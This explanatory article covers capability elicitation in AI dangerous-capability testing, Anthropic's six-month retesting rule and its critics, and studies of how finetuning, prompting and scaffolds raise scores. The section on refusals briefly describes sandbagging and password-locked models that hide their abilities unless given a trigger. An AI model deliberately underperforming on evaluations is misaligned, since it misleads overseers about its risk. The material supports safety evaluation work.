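# Elicitation effort as a testing trigger: the six-month finetuning rule and how elicitation changes measured AI risk

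## What is capability elicitation, and why would a developer test the same model twice?

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The results depend on both the model and how hard the testers try to get good performance from it. Capability elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task, by training it further, writing better instructions, giving it tools or letting it compute for longer. People keep finding better ways to do this, so a developer who tested a model in January and saw nothing alarming may have good reason to test the same model again in July.

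### How developers make and test a model

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of documents. This main training run, called pretraining, is the expensive part. The developer then finetunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Finetuning turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses certain requests.

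Finetuning is one kind of post-training enhancement, which *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines as any improvement that comes after the main training run. Better prompting is another kind, and so is scaffolding, a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps so that it can work through a long job as an agent. A developer or user can also use more test-time compute, the computation a model does while it works on a task, for instance by having it write a hundred answers and keeping the best. People measure test-time compute in attempts, dollars or tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that progress increasingly comes from post-training work, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

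*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a dangerous-capability test as a measure of what a model could enable a particular person, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. Because the test measures ability, a well-behaved model can still fail it, meaning that the model turns out to be able to do something dangerous.

Testers can't have a model attack a real hospital, so they use substitute tasks. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, divides the procedure into four steps: choosing a measure of the harm, building a proxy task that resembles the harmful one or contains easier parts of it, eliciting the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolating from that performance to the harm.

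Many proxy tasks are mundane. One task in the example protocol of METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomy, asks the model to find possible duplicates in a set of payment records. The model has to apply historical exchange rates and handle every time-zone oddity. METR puts the task among those that take a person between 16 and 64 hours. The task is harmless, but the next level up in the same suite includes writing a worm and turning a network into a botnet, and both kinds of task require long stretches of technical work without supervision.

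The testers first improve their set-up on practice tasks. Then they run the model several times on each of a separate set of test tasks, within a fixed token budget, and combine the scores. The repeats matter because, as METR found, success on a single task can vary a lot between runs, even with the same agent and prompt.

### A score belongs to a model and an effort

Suppose a developer has a finished model, M, and a test of 100 office and programming tasks, including the payment task. The four teams below test M, and each adds something to what the previous team did. The numbers are invented.

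| Set-up | What the testers do | Tasks M solves, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Paste in the task as written | 12 |
| Good prompt | Add two solved examples and ask for a plan and a final check | 21 |
| Tools | Put M in a scaffold where it can run code, keep notes and retry | 40 |
| Finetuning | Train M further on similar practice tasks, keeping the prompt and tools | 55 |

No team repeated the main training run. In the first three rows, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are identical. "M scores 12" is therefore incomplete, because M scores 12 with a plain prompt and 40 with a good prompt and tools.

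The elicitation gap is the difference between the score that testers obtained and the score reachable with a stated, greater effort:

gap = score with the greater effort − score with the effort spent

A team that stopped at the good prompt has a gap of 40 − 21 = 19 points relative to tools, and of 55 − 21 = 34 points relative to finetuning. A gap means little unless the greater effort is named, because the best possible effort is unknown. A fifth team might get M to 63. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measurement of dangerous capability as a lower bound on what is possible.

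Under-elicitation means testing a model with too little effort, so that the score understates what it can do. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that testers who skip elicitation may also underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. The causes can be simple. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) give examples that include a bug that cuts off the task instructions and an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of token budget left.

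Refusals can also make a model score below its ability. If M declines to write an exploit, it scores zero on an exploit-writing task even if it could have written one. Testers therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Sandbagging is a harder case. A sandbagging model performs below its ability on a test, either as its own strategy or because someone made it do so. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes deliberate examples of the second kind, models trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. A developer could in principle tamper with a model in a similar way to pass a particular test, and METR recommends active elicitation partly because it makes such gaming harder.

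Nine points on M's test and nine points on a chemistry quiz may represent very different amounts of progress, so Davidson and colleagues convert improvements into a compute-equivalent gain, the multiple of training computation that would have produced the same improvement. If M took an amount C of training computation, and an otherwise similar model without the enhancement would need C′ to match M with it, the gain is C′/C. For example, if the similar model needs five times M's training computation to solve 21 tasks from a plain prompt, the good prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on this test. The prompt may still be less valuable overall than five times the training, since many enhancements help in only one domain and extra training tends to help in all of them.

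### Threshold, trigger and margin

What a developer does with these scores depends on three separate choices, which are easy to run together.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must put stronger safeguards in place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one such threshold in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

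A testing trigger is the condition that obliges a developer to run a full round of tests, which Anthropic's policy called a comprehensive assessment. It determines when to test, not which results are dangerous. The term can be confusing because Anthropic also describes a capability threshold as a "trigger" for moving to stronger safeguards. In *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates the two by asking firms to describe both how they will judge whether a model has met a threshold and when and how often they will check, for example at every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in capability.

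The safety margin, which Anthropic calls a buffer, is the distance a developer keeps between a test result and the threshold to allow for error and later improvement. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, argues for a margin because the lab may be under-eliciting, it may want some months of warning, and elicitation may improve later. A developer can build the margin into the scoring. Anthropic's 2023 policy did this, as Davidson and colleagues describe it, by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and the threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. In METR's protocol, evaluators instead raise the measured score to account for further scaling or some months of further elicitation before comparing it with the threshold.

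Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 70 tasks and the margin is 20, so the developer must treat M as dangerous if it scores 50 or more. The team that stopped at tools reports 40 and clears M. The team that finetuned M reports 55 and can't clear it, although that score is still 15 tasks below the threshold. The two teams reach opposite decisions about the same model under the same policy. If the developer then decides to retest every eight months instead of every six, the written threshold and margin stay the same.

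But the margin may no longer be big enough. It has to last until the next test:

margin ≥ (improvement per month × months until the next test) + allowance for error

If better elicitation adds 3 points a month and the developer allows 2 points for error, it needs a margin of 20 points to test every six months and 26 to test every eight. A developer can therefore keep a narrower margin by testing more often. The hard part of this calculation is estimating the monthly improvement.

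### Why an unchanged model can become more dangerous

The most ordinary route is through users. A widely deployed model has many users trying many approaches, and METR points out that even when the weights are safe from theft, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper that tests elicitation methods, reports that people have in many cases drawn previously latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

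Developers improve their own models too. They finetune a released model further, or put it in a better agent program, without going back to the main training run. Some sell finetuning as a service, so customers can do part of this themselves.

Outsiders may also hold a model's weights, because the developer published them or because someone stole them. They can then finetune the model for a dangerous task and remove its refusals. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for finetuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so far more people can afford to enhance a frontier model than to train one. Anthropic's policy included headroom for the possibility that someone would steal the model in the months after testing, or modify it through Anthropic's own finetuning products, though Anthropic conceded that these future effects are very difficult to estimate.

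M may not keep climbing forever. Davidson and colleagues think some enhancements seem to be one-time gains, such as having a model answer many times and taking the most common answer. They also suspect that combining several enhancements on the same task brings diminishing returns. How much total improvement remained possible was an open question when they wrote.

Even an extremely good first test probably wouldn't let a developer avoid the second. A red team, the group that plays the attacker in a test, can imitate a lone terrorist using current methods, but it can't reproduce everything the machine-learning research community will invent afterwards. Redwood Research offers two remedies, which a developer can combine. The developer can forecast the improvements, or it can treat a changing situation as a series of short periods in which little changes and rerun the tests as scaffolding and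 post-training methods advance.

Retesting works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, though, where the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and respond by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. If the weights are already on other people's machines, a second test may confirm the danger, but the developer can't take the model back. Retesting is therefore a decent way to handle inventive users and the developer's own finetuning, but protection against stolen or published weights has to come from good security and a wide enough safety margin at the first test.

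### Two kinds of trigger

A developer deciding when to retest has two kinds of growth to watch. The first is growth in the underlying model, usually measured by effective compute, which counts both computation and better algorithms and expresses model strength as an equivalent multiple of training computation. If a new model uses twice the training computation of the old one, and its algorithms get twice as much out of each unit, it has roughly four times the effective compute. A trigger based on effective compute prompts a retest after a bigger or better training run.

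A trigger based on effective compute can miss M's rise from 12 tasks to 55, because Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of the pretrained model, and M's pretraining never changed. A second kind of trigger therefore covers accumulated post-training enhancement, but there is no accepted way to measure that enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is an obvious candidate, but Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's published results instead of running experiments, and they don't place high confidence in any single estimate.

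From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated finetuning and other elicitation improvements. The company measured the six months in calendar time. Both conditions applied to models already in use as well as to new ones.

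## What did the six-month rule require, and how was it applied?

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, called for new tests every three months (Anthropic, 2023). The company doubled the interval to six months a year later, and much of the argument about the six-month rule is about that change. Anthropic argued that running fewer rounds of tests would make each round better. A prominent critic thought the new wording committed Anthropic to less than the old wording had.

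### The three-month rule of 2023

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. ASL-2 covered the Claude models available at the time. ASL-3 added tighter security against theft of a model's weights and stronger barriers to misuse. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous capabilities to find out when one needed the next level.

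Version 1.0 committed Anthropic to testing after every fourfold jump in effective compute, even midway through a training run, and also "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". The compute condition guarded against training a model past a dangerous level before anyone checked.

The two conditions overlapped more in 2023 than later. Version 1.0 defined effective compute as roughly the computation a model would have needed without any improvements to pretraining or finetuning techniques, so under that definition better finetuning also increased effective compute. But Anthropic planned to track effective compute with measures such as the model's error in predicting text it hadn't seen. A better agent program doesn't change that error, so the quarterly test had to cover improvements of that kind.

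Anthropic also planned for tests that turned out to be too weak. If it became clear that testers had under-elicited a deployed model, and that the model could reach the warning scores, the company would stop deploying it to new customers, even if the model itself hadn't changed, and check existing uses for serious risks. It didn't expect to withdraw the model in most such cases, because it had set the warning scores below the level that worried it. In a true emergency, it would quickly add safeguards, conduct a post-mortem and change its policy.

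Anthropic thought at the time that higher safety levels might need more frequent tests, for instance at every doubling of effective compute. The next version of its policy instead allowed more time between tests, though all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2.

### Version 2.0, step by step

Version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, replaced the single instruction to test with a sequence of steps. To illustrate them, suppose Anthropic had finished a full round of tests on the hypothetical model M on January 15 and cleared it.

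The process began with a preliminary assessment, which checked whether M had become "notably more capable" than the last model to go through a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic committed to running it "routinely", on both new and existing models, "as needed". Either of two findings was enough for M to count as notably more capable.

One trigger was a fourfold or greater rise in effective compute, which Anthropic would measure with automated tests in risky domains. A footnote based the measure on the pretrained model's performance, which removed the overlap with finetuning that had existed in 2023. Anthropic planned to combine datasets from relevant fields, such as coding and science, into a weighted score. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure with a similar one.

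The other finding was that six months' worth of finetuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic wrote that this is "measured in calendar time, since we do not yet have a metric" for the effect of such improvements. One footnote describes the category as broad and gives better prompting and agent scaffolding as examples, so work that never changes the weights counts. Another says that finding an overall metric that includes these improvements is ongoing research. The clause is meant to track accumulated improvement but measures elapsed time instead, so M would still have been due for a test if Anthropic's engineers had done nothing for six months.

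The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at their own discretion, so Anthropic could react to a sudden improvement in, say, month two. The clause did not let the officer skip a required test, although the officer also made judgment calls where the policy's wording was unclear. If neither finding held and the officer ordered nothing, the policy required no further testing.

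For M, the six months ran out on July 15, and the comprehensive assessment began. It had four parts:

- Staff had to make a compelling case that they had mapped the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could misuse M, or in which M could do harm.
- They had to run tests that gave strong evidence that M lacked the necessary skills, and check during testing that a low score came from M and not from a badly designed test.
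- They had to elicit M's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could.
- They had to forecast, informally, how likely further training and elicitation were to raise the results before the next round.

A team that cleared M in July had to forecast how M would perform in the next round, the following January, when people would have better prompts and tools. Anthropic conceded that these forecasts were informal estimates and said it hoped to make them reliable enough to use in risk judgments.

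Ideally, testing and the deployment decision would finish within about a month of M reaching the "notably more capable" mark, so by mid-August. Staff wrote a Capability Report arguing that M was far enough below each threshold and recommending whether to deploy it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. If they chose to deploy M, they first had to share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

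If Anthropic's staff couldn't show that M was far enough below a threshold, the company would treat M as having crossed it, move M to ASL-3 safeguards, and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that M didn't need ASL-4. Anthropic expected there might be a long period when it couldn't show that a model was close to a threshold but couldn't rule out the danger either. If it couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it could block some of M's responses or use a weaker model for one domain. It would take M out of service only as a last resort.

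M could stay in use during the month of testing, so its safety margin had to last seven months rather than six. With the same invented figures (3 points of improvement a month, 2 points for error), that margin had to be 3 × 7 + 2 = 23 points. Under the old rule, 3 × 3 + 2 = 11 points was enough if Anthropic completed each quarterly round on time.

Anthropic kept the clause's wording in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. That spring's revisions dealt mainly with how to divide the capability thresholds and which insiders the security standard had to guard against.

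### Why Anthropic doubled the interval

In the change log of version 2.0, Anthropic gave the general reason that a three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

Anthropic (2026) gives a more concrete account on the web page where it records changes to the policy. In an October 2024 entry, the company reviewed its first year under the policy and listed where it had not met the exact requirements. For example, it had finished its most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic wrote that the delay had let its teams refine their elicitation and had produced higher-quality evaluations. The new policy would therefore clarify how to count the interval and extend it to six months, to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation.

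Three days is nothing in itself. At 3 points a month, M would gain about 0.3 points in that time. The interesting claim is that the deadline was hurting the tests, and it's a plausible one. In the invented table for M, a team that stops at a good prompt and never builds the tools misses 19 points of ability. Three extra months of waiting let elicitation improve by 9 points. If the extra time is what allows the team to build the tools, the slower schedule leaves Anthropic with a more accurate picture of M. More generally, a longer interval helps when

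reduction in the elicitation gap > improvement per month × months added

and does harm otherwise.

Anthropic's evidence that it satisfied this inequality is fairly weak, though. The company reported that three more days improved one round, which doesn't show that teams needed three more months, and it was judging its own lapse. Version 1.0 also already allowed Anthropic to reduce the work of frequent testing by doing it in stages, starting with something like a simple multiple-choice test and doing the thorough work only if the model did well on it. A company could have kept a light check every quarter and put its best elicitation into a heavier round twice a year.

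But version 2.0 also required more of each round. The old policy relied on tests specified in advance, while the new one required an affirmative argument that the model was far from each threshold. Anthropic explained that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or turn out stricter than the real threshold of concern. Writing an argument that covers every serious threat probably takes longer than rerunning a fixed set of tests, so the rest of the redesign partly explains the longer interval.

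In the same review, Anthropic acknowledged that some of the evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques "such as best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting". Best-of-N sampling means generating N answers and keeping the best, and chain-of-thought prompting means having the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Leaving these techniques out can make a model look much less capable than it is. For example, a model that solves a task one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. A tester who samples ten times and can recognise a good answer may therefore judge the model much more capable than a tester who samples once.

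Anthropic said that its internal Capability Report had disclosed the gaps and that it had begun to track such gaps systematically. It believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and it judged that all the lapses together posed minimal risk. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better.

Version 2.0 also committed Anthropic to commissioning a third-party review about once a year. The review would check whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures, but would not cover substantive outcomes. A reviewer would presumably notice that a round of testing had finished three days late, but could much more easily miss that the testers had not tried hard enough, because that is a question of substance.

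### "Routinely", and how much under-elicitation

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post published on the forum LessWrong soon after the new policy came out, called the six-month interval weaker than the original commitment but said that six months seemed fine for now. It argued that once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster, a developer should test the final model before deploying it rather than rely on tests run at some point in the past six months. The post also acknowledged that testing before every deployment delays releases and gives a lab a reason to rush, which is close to Anthropic's own complaint about the three-month deadline.

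The sharper objection was to the word "routinely". The six-month limit only triggers a comprehensive assessment when Anthropic checks whether it has passed, and Anthropic hadn't committed to how often it would check. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the update, found the objection contradictory because he took the policy to promise a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The author replied that if "routinely" meant at least once every two months, Anthropic could make a preliminary assessment at 5.5 months, find that six months hadn't yet passed, and not check again until 7.5 months. The comprehensive assessment would then start six weeks late, even though Anthropic had followed the policy as written.

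Including the month allowed for testing, M's margin in this example has to cover 8.5 months, so it rises from 23 points to 27.5. Another reader of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out that the old rule implied each round had to end within three months of the end of the last one. That is awkward for a company that doesn't know how long a thorough round will take, and presumably explains the three-day lapse. The new rule instead set when a round should start. The reader thought this very reasonable, but if the rule is read that way, Anthropic can't quite claim to complete an assessment every six months either.

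Neither side thought Anthropic intended to exploit the wording. The author was mostly annoyed that a loose commitment is harder to compare with those of other labs, and invited the company to say explicitly that it would assess its models at least every six months. This narrow criticism seems right. One added sentence would have fixed the problem, but version 2.2, seven months later, still contained the word "routinely".

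*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also disputed Anthropic's statement that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, citing both the missing techniques and Anthropic's own evaluation report on Claude 3, which the post quotes. In that report, Anthropic expected that it had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". It had removed the model's refusals by a method it considered worse than training a helpful-only model from scratch, and this might have damaged or hidden some abilities. Its prompting and scaffolding were likely far from optimal, especially in the tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the report, further finetuning could bring a "quite substantial" jump in the relevant abilities, but the evaluation teams still didn't believe that the model had reached any of the warning scores.

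In reply, a member of the Alignment Stress-Testing team stopped defending the disputed sentence and conceded that the under-elicitation had been significant, but held that the model was so far below the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have pushed it over one. The author had already said that this was unlikely in the last round. The two therefore agreed about the danger, and the remaining complaint was that a public statement had described the tests as better than they were.

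The reply has the right shape for an argument of this kind:

score + largest plausible elicitation gap < threshold

The team that stopped at a good prompt scored M at 21. If testers can say with some confidence that nobody will get more than another 34 points out of M, its true score is at most 55, well below the threshold of 70, so even a rough estimate of the gap is good enough. But if a stronger model scores 40 after the same effort, a gap of 34 points puts it at 74, over the threshold. The defence therefore gets weaker with every generation of models, and it works best for weaker models, where it is least needed. It also depends on an estimate of the gap, which testers who haven't tried the standard techniques are badly placed to make.

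### The rule and the Claude models

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release, a long report on how it tested the model. The clearest application of the six-month rule in these cards is a case where the rule did not require Anthropic to do anything.

In August 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an update of Claude Opus 4 with incremental improvements in reasoning and instruction-following. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) repeats the policy's two conditions and concludes that Opus 4.1 met neither relative to Opus 4, so new evaluations were "not required". Anthropic ran automated tests anyway to track the growth in capability and check its safety assumptions, and reported results for biological risk, autonomy and cyberattacks. The compliance statement gives no figure for effective compute, so readers cannot check that part of the conclusion. Opus 4 came out in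 May 2025, about three months earlier, which supports the conclusion on the six-month condition.

Under the 2023 rule, a round of tests would have been due after those three months, at about the time Opus 4.1 appeared. The voluntary tests partly substituted for that round, but they were lighter. Anthropic ran an abridged set of its usual safeguard evaluations and what it called a lightweight follow-up on alignment, because the way it had built the model led it to expect behaviour much like that of Opus 4. The exemption seems sensible for a release this small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, accepted that some threshold is needed, since nobody wants a tiny version change to trigger a full round of testing.

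Two months later Anthropic handled Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and faster model, differently. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5, the company had released its two most recent models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, under ASL-3. Because Haiku 4.5 was in a smaller class, Anthropic ran automated "rule-out" evaluations in biology and autonomy on the final version to confirm that it didn't need the same safeguards. Haiku 4.5 performed about as well as the earlier Sonnet 4 and stayed well below the ASL-3 thresholds, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

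The account of that decision mentions neither the fourfold rise nor the six months. On a literal reading, probably neither applied, because Sonnet 4.5 was only about two weeks old and was the stronger model. Anthropic needed the tests anyway, because it couldn't choose a safeguard level for a new model without them. That need arises with every release of a new class of model, regardless of timing.

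Anthropic described the testing in more general terms for the larger releases. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes safety tests "in line with the commitments" of the policy. The abstracts of the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) and the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 refer to work that the policy "mandated", without naming a trigger. None of these passages gives an example of a test that the six-month condition alone required, but they don't rule one out.

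Such a case would probably have been rare. Anthropic released new models in May, August, September and October 2025, and a company that tests a new flagship every few months will seldom go half a year without a full round of testing. The calendar condition was there for periods with fewer releases.

The six-month rule might also have mattered for older models that stayed in service, but its wording left a gap. Version 2.0 compared each model with "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment", not with its own last assessment. Read literally, a full assessment of a new flagship restarted the six-month period for every other model too. This could be a problem for a model like Sonnet 4, which Anthropic deployed under ASL-2 in May 2025 and whose six months would have run out in November. By then the company had tested Sonnet 4.5, but finding that Sonnet 4.5 was safe under ASL-3 doesn't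 show whether Sonnet 4, with six months of better prompts and tools, still belonged under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards. The October tests of Haiku 4.5 are better evidence, because Anthropic found it similar in performance to Sonnet 4 and it stayed well below the ASL-3 thresholds with that autumn's methods, though this is still an inference from one model to another. A new test of Sonnet 4 itself would have been the most direct application of the rule, but the cards named here all accompany new models.

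By early 2026 Anthropic was having more trouble interpreting its tests than deciding when to run them. On February 10, it said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold for automating AI research, which it had set at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, a commitment that depends on capability rather than dates. On February 24, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the six-month rule and moved the regular deadline to published Risk Reports. Anthropic committed to producing these every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

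## How far can finetuning, prompting and tools raise the score of a finished model?

The six-month rule was based on the assumption that a finished model gains ability as people find better ways to use it. Experiments support this, but the gain ranges from nothing measurable to more than half of a test's scale. It depends largely on how well the developer had already finetuned the model and on whether testers run it in the conditions it was finetuned for.

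### How each kind of enhancement works

Before finetuning, a model given METR's payment-records task may well write another exercise, as if continuing a textbook. Finetuning on examples of people following instructions makes it do the task instead.

Developers teach tool use in much the same way. For WebGPT, one of the systems that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, people answered about 6,000 questions with a web browser, and researchers finetuned GPT-3 on records of their actions. The model learned when to search and how to write commands the browser accepts. The gains don't extend to every task, though. Toolformer, a small model finetuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a translation system and a few other tools, improved a lot at maths and factual questions but hardly at all at translation.

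A few solved examples in the prompt show the model what a good answer looks like. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helps with problems that need several steps in a row, which language models are poor at, because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step.

A scaffold turns the model's text into actions and returns the results, so it determines whether the model finds out about its own mistakes. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared records of the same models attempting the same tasks in different scaffolds, which recent papers often call harnesses. In the pairs of runs it annotated in detail, the models began nearly all the repairs themselves (180 of 192 responses to a failure). The outcome usually depended on whether the scaffold reported the failure in a form the model could use. PI, a very lean scaffold, sets no default time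 limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never finished. In the OpenHands scaffold, Kimi K3 finished designing a repair for a payments pipeline, but it sent the same malformed edit four times and was cut off with no code written. The same design passed in two other scaffolds.

Testers can also generate several candidates and use a trained scorer to choose among them. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems, then finetuned it into a scorer that predicts which solutions are correct. On a new problem, the original model writes 100 solutions and the system submits the one the scorer rates highest. This works only if the model sometimes solves the problem and the scorer can recognise a right answer. Part of the gain comes from using more computation on each problem.

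### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR published an experiment that separated a developer's finetuning from testers' later work. METR wanted a rough idea of how large a safety margin for future elicitation should be.

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, broken servers to repair, a web game to copy, difficult science questions and estimation problems. It chose tasks it had not used while developing its agents, and gave each attempt 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

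A version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained scored 5% in a simple scaffold that could run commands and Python code, with one demonstration of an agent at work in its prompt. The June 2023 version, which had gone through OpenAI's post-training, scored 30% in the same scaffold. METR then switched to OpenAI's chat and function-calling formats, improved the prompts, and added tools for browsing, vision, file editing and structured reasoning. It also had the model propose eight actions at every step and used the one rated highest by a scorer trained on 8,947 human ratings. With these changes, the model scored 38%.

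OpenAI's post-training raised the score about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own 8-point gain was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with both no gain and a gain well above 8 points. METR tentatively concluded that most of the improvement comes from competent basic finetuning, and that dramatic further gains are hard to get once a developer has done it.

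GPT-4's score rose from 5% to 30% with no change in its pretraining, so a trigger based on effective compute would miss this improvement.

METR thought its figures might be too high. It had picked tasks of suitable difficulty for its agents, and included some task families only after seeing a related agent succeed at least once, which would exaggerate the differences between agents in that range. It had also spent only a day or two on prompting the pretrained model, so the 5% starting point was probably unfairly low.

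The figures might also be too low, and METR expected substantial room for further improvement. It could finetune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered limited methods, and it had skipped some obvious techniques, such as finetuning the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. The tasks were also not especially dangerous, with question answering and reasoning making up about three-fifths of the total weight and cybersecurity 2%. OpenAI had presumably worked hardest on skills its customers wanted, so easy improvements may have remained in the skills that safety testers worry about.

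Two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. Testers can accidentally lower a model's score by choosing a poor scaffold, and this is easier than raising it.

### Converting gains into training computation

Three months before METR's experiment, Davidson and colleagues had compared a range of enhancements by their compute-equivalent gain, C′/C, where C is the training computation a model received and C′ is the amount it would need to do as well without the enhancement.

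One of the paper's conversions of prompting gains into training computation compares two sizes of GPT-3, with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Both were trained on 300 billion tokens, so their training computation was roughly proportional to their size, and the larger model took 175 / 6.7 ≈ 26 times as much. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the small model with solved examples in its prompt beat the large one without them, so the examples raised the score more than a 26-fold increase in training computation did. On two other tests, the small model with examples beat only a model of 13 billion parameters, a gain equivalent to about twice the training computation.

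When no small model overtakes a large one, Davidson and colleagues assume that multiplying training computation by a given factor always adds the same number of points. In one maths experiment, about 200 times more training computation added 20 points, and a better way of training the scorer added 8. The better scorer was therefore equivalent to multiplying training computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

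Most of the enhancements they studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The table gives a selection of their estimates.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE; lower elsewhere | None | 5 to 50 |
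| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 |
| A scorer choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 |
| Finetuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science; over 67 on harder maths | 10% | 1 |
| Finetuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many other language tests | 0.3% | 1 |

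The gains are harder to interpret than the costs. The figure of 3,900, for example, is based on which outputs human raters preferred, and the finetuning was meant to produce outputs that raters prefer.

A very large gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on the test in question, because any real improvement then equates to an enormous multiple of the training computation. When Davidson and colleagues fitted a line to results on one set of maths problems, they estimated a 1,200,000-fold gain from finetuning combined with majority voting, and they considered some of the resulting estimates implausible.

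At the other extreme, the measure can't be calculated when an enhancement makes a new kind of task possible. A bare language model can't run code or browse the web however long it is trained, so no value of C′ exists. This is a serious gap for safety testing because many of the most worrying tasks are agent tasks.

The comparisons have other weaknesses. One of the large models was undertrained for its size, which made step-by-step reasoning look better than it was. Estimates from a newer family of models were smaller. Researchers also tend to publish results on tests where their method does well. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, Eli and Joel looked for a trend over time in this kind of data. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that the data were insufficient, in particular because nobody knew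 how well different enhancements combine.

### The same model in different scaffolds

The models in these early studies are now several generations old. By 2026, researchers were testing much stronger models in different scaffolds with everything else fixed, and some found large differences in scores.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on general-assistant tasks in three scaffolds: a plain loop of acting and observing, one that writes a plan and then carries it out, and one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. Starace had switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so a scaffold that makes a model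 plan may partly replace reasoning the model would otherwise have done on its own.

In *Finding the Right Fit*, a scaffold's effect on the score depended heavily on the model. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 57% in OpenHands and 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra scored 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 92% of tasks in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and 70% in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one point across scaffolds.

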